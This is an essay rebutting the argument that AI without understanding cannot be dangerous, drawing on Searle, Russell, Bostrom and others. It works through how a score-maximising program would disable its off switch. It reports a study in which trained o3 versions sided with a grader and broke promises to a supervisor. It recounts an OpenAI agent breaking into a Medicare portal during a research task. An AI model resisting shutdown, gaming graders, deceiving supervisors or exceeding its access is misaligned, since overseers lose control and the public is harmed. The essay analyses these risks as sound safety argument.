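# The argument that AI cannot be dangerous because it does not truly understand

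## The Chinese room and the step from "no understanding" to "no danger"

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write, translate and hold conversations, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether such systems understand any of it. Many people who think these systems understand nothing conclude that AI could not do humanity serious harm. They argue that a system that only manipulates symbols according to rules has no understanding or desires, and that people who warn of danger wrongly assume it has a mind. The claim about understanding owes most to John Searle (1932–2025), an American philosopher at Berkeley, who published the Chinese room thought experiment in 1980. His paper does not take the further step from "no understanding" to "no danger".

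Popular versions differ over what the machine is missing. Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, traces the fear of an AI uprising to our habit of crediting machines with human emotions and drives. Edesess (2026), in *Profound confusion vexes AI 'doomers'*, starts from how large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, work: they learn from large amounts of text which words tend to follow which. Microsoft's Bing chatbot once produced declarations of love for the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose and pleas that he leave his wife. Edesess argues that the chatbot was working as designed, producing the kind of word sequence found in romance novels, and that such output is "predictable and not inherently dangerous". But this explanation doesn't show that the output is harmless, because it applies equally to another case Edesess recounts, in which a teenager killed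 himself after a chatbot encouraged him to.

The AI researcher Saba gives the most explicit version of the argument in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*. Saba sets aside the harm done by hurricanes and by people who misuse knives or nuclear energy, and asks how a machine could be dangerous through its own intelligence. It would have to adopt a goal, break it into subgoals, and know that it had reached one subgoal before moving to the next. That requires telling true from false, which Saba holds language models cannot do. Saba adds that they have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and so "can never be harmful", except to people gullible enough to trust everything they produce.

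Without the details, the reasoning comes to this:

1. AI systems have no genuine understanding. They produce the right responses without grasping what the words or symbols mean.
2. Only something with genuine understanding can pose a serious threat.
3. So AI systems pose no serious threat.

The argument is valid. Philosophers have debated its first premise, that AI does not truly understand, for more than four decades, but the second, that a system without understanding cannot be dangerous, is usually assumed without argument. Whether the second premise is believable depends on what "understanding" means here, and therefore on which abilities Searle denied the machine and which he granted it.

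### Inside the room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) took as his example some programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a reader will say no, even though the answer isn't in the story. Schank's programs could give similar answers by drawing on stored information about what normally happens in restaurants. Some enthusiasts concluded that the machine literally understood the story.

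To test the idea, Searle imagined doing the computer's job by hand. A man who knows no Chinese is locked in a room and given three batches of Chinese writing. The second comes with rules in English for matching it to the first, and the third comes with more rules, which tell him what Chinese characters to hand back. These rules are the program, and they identify characters only by their shapes. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he returns the answers, but he doesn't know this. He eventually gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable from those of native Chinese speakers". He answers questions about English stories equally well, but in English he knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while in Chinese he knows only which symbols follow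 which. Searle argues that the man has everything the program could give a computer and still understands no Chinese, so the computer doesn't understand it either, or at least not by virtue of the program.

Ten years later, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle turned this into a short derivation. Programs are purely formal, consisting only of rules for handling symbols, which he called syntax. Minds also have semantics, or meaning, since thoughts are about things. Syntax is not enough for semantics, so no program is enough for a mind. The room supports the claim about syntax, and Searle illustrated it with a variation in which the man gets bored and decides to read the characters as chess moves, while somebody at the window takes them for stock-market predictions. Nothing in how the man shuffles the characters favours one reading over another.

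Searle thought his argument also applied to other kinds of computer, including neural networks, the family to which today's language models belong. He imagined a gym full of English speakers, each doing the work of one node in the network. The gym could give correct Chinese answers even though nobody in it spoke Chinese, and one man working through the steps in sequence could carry out the same computation. So if the argument works against Schank's restaurant programs, it also works against a language model.

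The Chinese room argument still doesn't establish the premise that AI systems understand nothing. Searle held that brains are thinking machines, and he regarded it as an open question whether people could build a thinking system out of other materials. He was arguing against the idea that a program is enough *by itself* for understanding. The premise also requires that nothing else about the machine supplies understanding. Searle believed this of ordinary computers, and he called the idea that their hardware might happen to give off consciousness scientifically out of the question. But he also wrote that the Chinese room was never supposed to refute that idea.

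### Terms that run together

Searle used the term "strong AI" for the thesis he attacked, that running the right program is enough to have a mind. He accepted "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, as they are for studying the weather. The labels confuse newcomers because "strong" here does not mean powerful. Strong AI could be false even if a program outperformed every person alive.

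Four other terms also need to be distinguished. Genuine understanding is grasping what words or symbols mean, as the man in the room does with the English word "hamburger". Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief that it is raining is about the rain. It has nothing to do with acting on purpose. Consciousness is having subjective experience, such as feeling thirsty. A state can be conscious without having intentionality, as when someone feels a vague anxiety about nothing in particular. Competence is how reliably a system brings about the outcomes it is aimed at, whatever goes on inside it. Searle gave an example of competence without intentionality: "My desk adding machine has calculating capacities, but no intentionality." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that his later summaries put the conclusion in terms of consciousness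 and intentionality, a shift that the 1980 argument does not directly support.

Many critics dispute the inference from the man to the machine. According to the systems reply, which Searle had met at Berkeley, the man does not understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rulebook, scratch paper and stock of characters does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and characters and do every step in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand the Chinese stories. Some critics respond that the man's head might also hold a second mind that does understand Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have reached no consensus on whether Searle's argument is sound. The question of danger can be addressed without settling this dispute, because Searle and the defenders of the systems reply agree about the room's output.

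### What Searle lets the machine do

Searle stipulates that the man's answers are in perfect Chinese. If they were clumsy, a believer in strong AI could say that the man was running the wrong program. So the argument never relies on the machine performing badly.

Searle extended his argument in answering what he called the robot reply, which came from Yale. Its defenders proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it could see, walk about and hammer nails. They claimed that this robot would understand. Searle imagined putting the man from the Chinese room inside the robot. Some of the symbols the man receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors in the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes. Searle concluded that the robot has no intentional states and is "simply moving about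 as a result of its electrical wiring and its program". Even on this account, the robot still walks about and hammers nails.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more violent version, in which a giant robot of this kind smashes much of Tokyo while Searle, without knowing it, follows the instructions in his notebooks. The example is meant to show that Searle would not be the agent and so would not be guilty. For the question of danger, it hardly matters who the agent is, or whether there is one, because the damage to Tokyo is the same.

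Searle also made this point in general terms. He wrote in the same paper that a system can have "human capacities in some realm without having any intentionality at all", and said that the habit of judging minds by behaviour hides this. Nearly thirty years later he told Almond (2009), in an interview for the website Machines Like Us, that engineers could in principle make something that behaved exactly like a person but had "no mental life at all", though he added that this might be impossible in practice.

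Searle assumes a program that speaks perfect Chinese but does not show that anyone can write one. As late as 2001, the critic Robert Damper, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, dismissed the assumption as close to science fiction. The Chinese room is therefore not evidence that AI will be highly capable or that it will be weak, and people who cite it as a reason to expect weak machines have misread it.

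Searle's comparison of simulated understanding to simulated fires and storms bears on whether a machine understands, not on whether it can do harm. Searle wrote that nobody supposes a computer simulation of a five-alarm fire will burn the neighbourhood down, or that a simulated rainstorm will leave us drenched. Someone might infer that a simulated villain can hurt only simulated people, but this overlooks what the simulation produces. Simulating a storm produces numbers about rain, whereas simulating a Chinese speaker produces actual Chinese sentences, which people can read and act on. If the symbols control a robot's arm, the robot can hit someone with a hammer.

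### Two senses of "understanding"

Two systems could therefore say and do all the same things even if only one of them understood, in Searle's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that if no test of language use can reveal "real" understanding, it is "undetectable, causally inert, and irrelevant". Searle would have objected to this as a description of people. He told Almond that humans and animals need consciousness and intentionality to feed, fight and flee. The two positions are compatible if mental states cause what we do and some other mechanism causes what the machine does, just as a heart and a mechanical pump can both move blood. But even then, we could not infer what a machine can do from its lack of understanding.

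In the everyday sense of "understand", by contrast, a lack of understanding makes performance worse. A teacher who says that a pupil does not understand fractions expects the pupil to get stuck on an unfamiliar problem. Schank's own usage was closer to this sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he meant that his program could construct a chain of causes and effects representing what had happened in a story, which can be checked.

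Much of the appeal of the argument for "no danger" comes from switching between these senses. The premise that AI understands nothing rests on the Chinese room, so it uses "understand" in Searle's sense. The premise that only something that understands can be a threat seems obvious because we picture a thing without understanding as a blunderer, which is the everyday sense. If "understand" means the same thing in both premises, one of them loses its support.

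If "understanding" has its everyday meaning, the argument is that a machine without it will never be capable enough to be a serious threat. This "ability argument" is a good hypothesis, but it has to be tested against what machines can do, and the Chinese room doesn't support it. The views of the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose would support it better. As Almond put it to Searle, Penrose thinks that brains depend on physics no computer can reproduce, so a simulated brain would not even behave correctly.

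Saba's argument about subgoals shows how easily the senses get confused. Saba says that a system must *know* it has finished one stage of a plan before it starts the next. But a thermostat, one of Searle's clear examples of a thing with no beliefs, turns the heating off when the room is warm enough. If knowing requires a mind, a machine can move from one stage to the next without knowing anything, as long as some part of it registers the result. If knowing only means registering the result, we can test by experiment whether language models can do it.

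In Searle's sense of "understanding", a machine without understanding can behave exactly as it would if it understood. The Chinese room lacks no ability, so lack of ability can't be what makes such a machine safe. A defender of the argument needs another reason why a fully competent system with no mind would be harmless. The reason usually given is that a machine without a mind has no real wants, and so cannot set out to harm anyone. Cashmore's appeal to missing drives and Saba's remark about missing desires and intentions are versions of this motive argument. Searle made it himself in his 2014 review of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines far more capable than people.

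## The claim that a machine without a mind has no motive to harm us

Searle reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the New York Review of Books in October 2014, under the title "What Your Computer Can't Know". Bostrom had asked what would happen if people built a superintelligence, an intellect that far outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest. Searle concluded that the prospect of such computers "rising up and killing us, all by themselves, is not a real danger".

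### Searle's review of *Superintelligence*

Searle starts by distinguishing features of the world that depend on us from those that don't. Ned O'Gorman, summarising the review for The Hedgehog Review (2014), gives the examples of mountains and molecules, which exist whatever anyone thinks about them, and money and marriage, which exist only because conscious people treat certain things as money or marriage. Searle calls features of this second kind observer-relative.

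Searle held that computation by machines is observer-relative too. When a person adds 2 and 2, the adding is real whether or not anyone is watching, but a pocket calculator's electrical changes count as adding only because people can read them that way. The blog post *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite* (2017) quotes a passage in which he wrote that there is "no psychological reality at all" to what happens in the calculator. He took the same view of information. In The New York Review of Books, he replied to Luciano Floridi, whose book he had reviewed alongside Bostrom's, that computers and temperature gauges contain information only in a derivative sense, which depends on conscious minds.

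Searle then turned to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He denied that it had literally played chess, because it was not conscious of anything. Searle argued that to play and win, Kasparov had to be conscious that he was playing, and conscious of such things as a knight threatening his queen.

In the last step of his argument, Searle claimed that the malice we fear in a superintelligence would have to be real, and that real malice requires consciousness. He thought that computers have no beliefs, desires or motivations, and that it is therefore unrealistic to imagine them "intentionally setting out on their own to destroy us".

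Searle thought that appropriate behaviour is enough for many purposes. In his view, if a machine pilots a plane, drives or beats us at chess, it makes no difference to us that it is not conscious. He also found it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human they recognised. So he accepted that a machine without a mind could do jobs in which mistakes kill people, and that it could be a weapon. The popular slogan that AI can't be dangerous because it doesn't understand goes further than Searle, who denied only that computers would attack us intentionally and on their own initiative.

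In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Peter Levine took the review to mean that computers want nothing, and so are no more likely than tables and chairs to rise up against us. He added that computers would not object if we changed their instructions to keep ourselves in charge.

Even if computation is observer-relative, that doesn't make a computer safe. A banknote stops being money if everyone stops treating it as money, but a guided missile still hits its target if everyone stops treating its guidance system as a computer. Changes in the machine's electronic states steer the missile, and Searle himself held that such changes are observer-independent.

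### Danger without malice

Bostrom had tried to keep the question of consciousness out of his book. He described his definition of superintelligence as "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. In a footnote, he made no assumption about whether a superintelligent machine could have "true intentionality". He disagreed with Searle and thought it could, but added that "this seems irrelevant to the concerns of this book". Searle's review mentions neither passage.

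Bill Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replied within weeks that Searle was wrong because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. He argued that Searle's own examples, computers that drive cars and fly planes, are already dangerous, and that this is why Google had put so much effort into making its self-driving cars safe. The philosopher David Chalmers had made a similar point in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), arguing that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly conscious or intelligent.

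Rob Bensinger used the chess example against Searle in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. He imagined a person trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush them. That person would care which outcomes Deep Blue tends to bring about and how capably it does so, not whether it meets the definition of a chess player. Bensinger argued that Bostrom was imagining something like Deep Blue that could rearrange physical objects in general instead of chess pieces. He also gave a real case of harm without malice, in which faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of automated trades in forty-five minutes in 2012 and lost the company $440 million.

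The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who wrote the field's standard textbook with Peter Norvig, argues that whether a machine is dangerous does not depend on whether it is conscious. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he asks the reader to imagine being given a program and asked whether it threatens humanity. The reader analyses the code and finds that, when run, it will form and carry out a plan that ends in the destruction of the human race, just as a chess program forms and carries out a plan to defeat its opponent. Learning that the code will also produce a form of machine consciousness would not change the reader's prediction, because the prediction was based on the code. Russell concludes that "it's competence, not consciousness, that matters".

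Russell's thought experiment works against the motive argument because it shows that we can predict a catastrophe without first deciding whether the machine wants one. It doesn't show that anyone could write such a program. A critic who thinks that a system without understanding could never plan so effectively is making the ability argument, and Russell assumes in his example that this critic is wrong.

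Searle could still say that a disaster of this kind would not be *malicious*, and by his definition he would be right. But then his conclusion is only about how to describe the disaster. To be reassured, we would need a reason to think that a machine without desires won't do what a hostile person would do.

### How a score can do the work of a motive

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment for the website Edge, Russell described the main concern as "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". By quality he meant expected utility, which a program can calculate without feeling anything. For each action open to it, the program estimates how probable each outcome is, multiplies that probability by the outcome's score, and adds up the results:

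expected score of action *a* = Σ P(outcome | *a*) × score(outcome)

A program that calculates a total score for each possible action and takes the one with the highest total has an objective, meaning an outcome or score that its choices tend to increase. Calling this an objective doesn't imply that the program wants anything.

In an invented example, a program runs a chemical plant and has 100 units of resources to divide between output and a safety margin, such as spare cooling. The designers give it one point for each unit of output and forget to score the margin. A 70–30 split earns 70 points, while putting everything into output earns 100. The program therefore leaves the margin at zero, which endangers the people who work there even though it has no motive to harm them.

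Suppose the designers notice the mistake and award a tenth of a point for each unit of margin. Moving one unit from output to margin still loses 0.9 points, so the highest-scoring plan still has no margin. A rule requiring at least 20 units would solve the problem, but designers can write such a rule only for a danger they have thought of. Making the program more competent doesn't help. A crude program that compared only three plans, with margins of 50, 35 and 20 units, would choose the last and keep some cooling by luck, whereas a better program would find the plan with no margin.

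Russell wrote that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". This does not always happen, because some variables have no effect on the objective. In the chemical plant, the margin disappears because it competes with output for the same 100 units, but the program would have no reason to repaint the walls if their colour made no difference to output.

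The same arithmetic gives a program a reason to avoid being switched off. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that finishing a task earns 100 points, but there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody will switch the program off first and it will earn none. If it does nothing about this, its expected score is 90. If it can disable the switch by giving up 2 points, its expected score is 98, so it disables the switch. The result is the same whatever the task is. Bostrom's examples were machines that calculate the decimals of pi, make paperclips or count grains of sand, and he argued that any of them could have reason to acquire resources and remove threats. Russell wrote that a sufficiently capable system would pursue these aims "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task".

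Not every program has an incentive to resist being switched off. A program might score more points for stopping when asked, or lose more than it gains by protecting itself. To resist, it would also have to be able to represent its off switch and do something about it, which a chess computer can't. But a machine can achieve most objectives more easily if it keeps running, so designers have to work to remove the incentive to resist.

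The comparison with tables and chairs fails because a table doesn't compare actions and choose between them. Levine was right that a computer need not resent new instructions. But if it is still choosing by its old score, a plan that lets people replace that score may score lower than one that prevents them from doing so.

### Could a machine without desires follow a long plan?

In *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2023) offered a more careful version of the motive argument. He updated the Chinese room for language models by replacing the rulebook with a book of 175 billion numbers. The person inside receives a string of numbers that encodes a question to a chatbot. After multiplying and adding for about a million years, the person produces another string that encodes the chatbot's answer, without understanding either string.

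Huemer thought such systems' lack of understanding could make them more dangerous in some ways. He gave the example of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber car killed in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road. The software detected her about six seconds before the collision but did not recognise her as a person until it was too late. He also thought a computer error in a military system might start a war.

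Huemer accepted that a machine without literal desires could do harm through a programming error, but he thought it very unlikely to cause human extinction that way. Killing everyone would take a very complicated plan, with a response to each thing people did to save themselves, and only a tiny fraction of the enormous number of possible sequences of actions would work. The Uber car's failure to brake involved no such plan, and the car didn't swerve to follow Herzberg when she moved.

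Huemer is right that a random fault is unlikely to produce a long, effective plan, but desires are not the only other possible source of one. To beat Kasparov, Deep Blue also had to find one of the few good lines of play among an enormous number, with a response to whatever he did. It did this by searching through moves and scoring the positions they led to. If Searle is right, it had no desires. A complicated plan requires a process that selects actions by their results, and the expected-score procedure is such a process.

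That answer applies only to systems that select actions in this way. Huemer doubted that training would happen to give a neural network the rare settings that lead it to exterminate people. A commenter on his post wrote that game-playing programs such as AlphaZero already pursued an objective, but that the language models of the time did not seem close to doing so. The dispute therefore depends partly on what objectives trained systems have and how they acquire them.

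### Whose goals are they?

In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, Mark Bishop, a professor at Goldsmiths in London, argued that a robot without understanding, consciousness or creative insight can't form goals of its own. Its apparently goal-directed behaviour at best reflects "a deep rooted longing in its designer". On this view, it would try to subjugate humanity only if an engineer had explicitly programmed it to do so. Bishop did fear autonomous weapons, but for other reasons.

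One of Bishop's own anecdotes is a problem for this view. In 2011, two automated pricing programs on Amazon kept raising their prices in response to each other until an out-of-print book about flies cost more than $23 million. Neither designer can have wanted this. Bishop could answer that each program was following a rule written by a person, but this defence is harder to make for systems that learn.

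In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström grants Searle, for the sake of argument, that machines have no real desires. He calls whatever plays the same part in a machine a "z-desire", with the "z" standing for zombie. His example is a strong chess program that evaluates positions with a formula, whose numbers it adjusts by playing many fast games against versions of itself. The program may come to give a high value to having both rooks on the same file when the pawns stand in a certain way, and start moving its rooks there, although no programmer told it to. Häggström asks why a superintelligent machine couldn't form a z-desire to wipe out humanity in the same way.

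The chess program refutes only part of Bishop's claim. Its programmers chose the goal of winning, even though they didn't choose the rook moves that serve it. A stronger test would be a system that had learned to pursue a goal its developers hadn't chosen, even when that goal conflicted with what they wanted.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind at Apollo Research and OpenAI, reported in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. The two kinds of model act alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

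To separate them, the researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of programming and users or OpenAI's leaders preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only what each party liked, never how AI models behaved, so the copies could not simply imitate behaviour they had read about. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared the styles they chose. If a copy followed the grader's supposed preference, it was not because it thought users wanted the same thing.

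The researchers first checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please one party, and it identified the right party each time. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents set users against leaders, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little.

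Another experiment gave the model a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. With those preferences swapped, it broke the promise 9% of the time. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

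These results count against Bishop. The researchers planted the information about what the grader liked, but nobody programmed the model to put the grader ahead of the company's leaders, and that tendency grew during training. A defender of Bishop could reply that OpenAI built the grader, so the behaviour still comes from the developers. In a sense it does, but what the developers scored can differ from what they wanted, as it did in the chemical plant. The evidence is limited. The tests covered a narrow range of mostly programming tasks, the strength of the trend varied between them, and a model that had been through safety training might behave differently.

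One incident outside the laboratory involved an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while working on a health research task. It accessed both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI later told the agency responsible that the model had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through its public reporting interface, without a private account or password. The company said it discovered the activity in mid-August, and it notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach.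 Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that revealed delays and worries in Canberra.

Neither researching health statistics nor breaking into a server that holds them requires malice towards Australia. If the agent broke in because doing so led to useful data, the break-in was a means to finishing the task, like the rook moves in Häggström's chess program. The outward facts alone can't establish whether this was its reason, let alone whether it wanted the data the way a human researcher would.

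The experiments on o3 leave the same question open. Højmark and colleagues write of a model's "beliefs", but they require only that the model act on the planted information as if it were true. Searle could accept all their figures and still deny that o3 believed or wanted anything. Their measure also can't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other objective. That difference matters for safety even if Searle is right, because the second kind of model has no reason to keep satisfying the grader once the grader can no longer affect it.

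Huemer thought extinction would require a long plan with a response to every human countermeasure, and neither case involved anything like that. Whether machines could carry out such a plan depends on their competence, and many sceptics expect a lack of understanding to keep that competence low.

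## The claim that a machine without understanding must stay limited

A machine's behaviour can be evidence for or against the ability argument, though it may never settle whether the machine wants anything. People who make the argument predict that machines will fail at tasks that require understanding, and we can compare those predictions with what machines have done since.

A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten gave a layman's version, writing that consciousness is the only known way to get inferential reasoning and brand-new ideas. A machine without consciousness, the reader argued, can never go beyond its design, so it is dangerous only in the way a badly built nuclear reactor is.

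### Mathematical insight

Bishop argues that a permanent "humanity gap" separates minds from computers, because computers lack consciousness, understanding and mathematical insight. He expects computers to keep improving at particular tasks, such as driving and predicting the weather, but he thinks a person working with an AI will always be more powerful than that AI on its own.

Bishop's argument about consciousness, which he calls "Dancing with Pixies", starts from the fact that any physical object passes through a series of states. With suitable labels, somebody could match those states to the steps of one particular run of a program. If running the program were enough to produce consciousness, a cup of tea would be conscious too. Bishop finds this absurd, so he concludes that running a program is never enough. For understanding, he relies on the Chinese room. Even if both arguments are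 sound, neither lets us forecast what a program will be able to do, because neither concerns how well it performs.

Penrose argued from mathematical insight that a machine without understanding must stay limited. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true arithmetical statement unprovable. Penrose argued that human mathematicians can nevertheless see that this statement is true, so they must be doing something no computer can do. The usual reply is that mathematicians can see only that the statement is true if the rules are consistent. A machine can prove that conditional as well as a person can, and people have no general method for telling whether a complicated set of rules is consistent.

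If Penrose were right, we would expect computers to struggle where mathematics needs new ideas. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The solution proved that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026).

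Two months later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Mathematicians have long known shortcuts for calculating the determinants of large grids. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid.

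Bishop could reply that people still supplied some of the insight. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, though OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that blowup can happen with no outside force (Terence Tao, 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*). This stronger result fits Bishop's forecast that people with AI will outdo AI alone. People also chose all these problems. The reader of Astral Codex Ten asked for an AI that posed a question its programmers never imagined, and solving a famous problem doesn't meet that test. But it is hard to maintain that computers lack whatever insight it takes to *prove* deep theorems.

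Even if Bishop's forecast always holds, it offers little protection. A person working with an AI can beat a rogue AI only if the person is watching it, and OpenAI took about two months to notice that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal.

Mathematical ability can also be dangerous in itself, because the security of the internet depends on mathematics. In a joint statement with OpenAI in December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company, in tests of models it had not yet released, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they had always been there. The companies said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards. They still withheld their methods and moved up their own switch to those standards, which had been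 several years away, to the first half of 2027.

The statement doesn't reveal how much of the work the models did, and finding a weakness is different from exploiting it. But both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, which would be pointless if the models couldn't give useful help.

### Lizards, crows and the physical world

In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an AI that could successfully turn on us was probably centuries away, because robots understand so little of their surroundings. He wrote that the Roomba, made by his company iRobot, can avoid stairs and circle over a dirty patch until it is clean, but it treats a person like any other obstacle and doesn't know that houses exist. He thought we would be "spectacularly lucky" to have AI with the intentionality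 of a lizard within thirty years. To turn on us successfully, he argued, an AI would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or other tools that could out-manipulate people, and enough understanding of humans to outwit them.

Brooks's thirty-year forecast is hard to check, because it runs until 2044 and nobody has a test for the intentionality of a lizard. His list of missing abilities is easier to check, and it has held up well on the physical world. In November 2026 Robohub reported that a new study of the field, AI100, still listed embodied AI, which acts through a body, among the open grand challenges. Models also have trouble with seeing. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set six leading models 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops, which people solve by looking back and forth across the picture. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6% of them, while three people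 averaged 96.1%.

Brooks's list is less useful for judging what software can do through a network connection. The agent that entered the Medicare portal didn't need hands. Brooks also wrote that the machine learning of his day didn't help a machine work out what its knowledge implied, or what would follow if that knowledge were false. Mathematicians do both when they prove something by contradiction, and AI systems now write proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades.

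Brooks supported his view with a study of 95 past predictions about human-level AI, in which experts did no better than anyone else. In a comment quoted by MIRI, Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the study, found it curious that Brooks first said everyone was guessing and then confidently said human-level AI was too far off to worry about.

Landgrebe and Smith (2022) argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least as intelligent as people, or that copes about as well with the problems of the world. In their view, engineers could build AGI only by writing software that emulates the human brain and nervous system, which would require a mathematical model that predicts how the brain behaves. They conclude that AGI is impossible because the brain is a complex system, and nobody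 can build such a model of a complex system. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine.

The weak step is the claim that emulation is the only way. Deep Blue's programmers did not have to model Kasparov's brain to beat him, and developers train a neural network by adjusting its numbers until its answers score well, without any theory of how a brain would produce them. The comparison with perpetual motion fails because physics rules out every design for a perpetual motion machine, while the mathematics of complex systems would rule out only one route to AGI. Landgrebe and Smith argue separately against the other routes, but their claim that AGI is impossible is then only as certain as those arguments.

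Landgrebe and Smith forecast that no machine will *ever* match the general abilities even of a crow, and one section of their book is titled "Why conversation machines are doomed to fail". The book came out in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. People now hold long conversations with chatbots about subjects that no programmer prepared for, which is hard to reconcile with that title, though Landgrebe and Smith might say that this falls short of mastering language. The crow is a better example for them, because no robot can do everything a crow does to stay alive. But a machine with less general ability than a crow could still be dangerous if it can do something a crow can't, such as find a flaw in the internet's cryptography.

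### Learning from text alone

Searle assumed that a program could produce perfect Chinese and asked whether it would understand. In *Climbing towards NLU*, the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) rejected that assumption for systems that learn only from the form of language. They distinguished form, the marks or sounds of a language, from meaning, which connects those forms to something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to convey. They argued that a system that learns only from form can't learn meaning, and that this would eventually show in what it says.

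They illustrated this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similar messages, and A accepts the reply. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what the words refer to and can't help.

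When Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2, a language model of the time, with the same emergency, it generated the response "You're not going to get away with this!"

Later chatbots give sensible advice about bears, but that alone does not refute Bender and Koller. As Neon Vagabond's *To Dissect an Octopus* points out, they meant their scenarios as illustrations, not as tests of whether a system had learned meaning. However, their reason for expecting failure overlooks that a system might learn general patterns that also work for new messages. They thought that because people constantly have new things to say, an octopus without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. Nobody could have memorised the proof of VP ≠ VNP, for example, because it did not exist yet.

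Bender and Koller also limited their claim to systems that learn from form alone. They accepted that a system might learn some meaning from photographs paired with text, or from code paired with tests that specify what it should do. Developers now train their leading models on pictures and on automatically graded tasks, as OpenAI did with o3. Bender and Koller's argument doesn't cover these models, so their success doesn't contradict it, and it gives no reason to expect them to stay limited.

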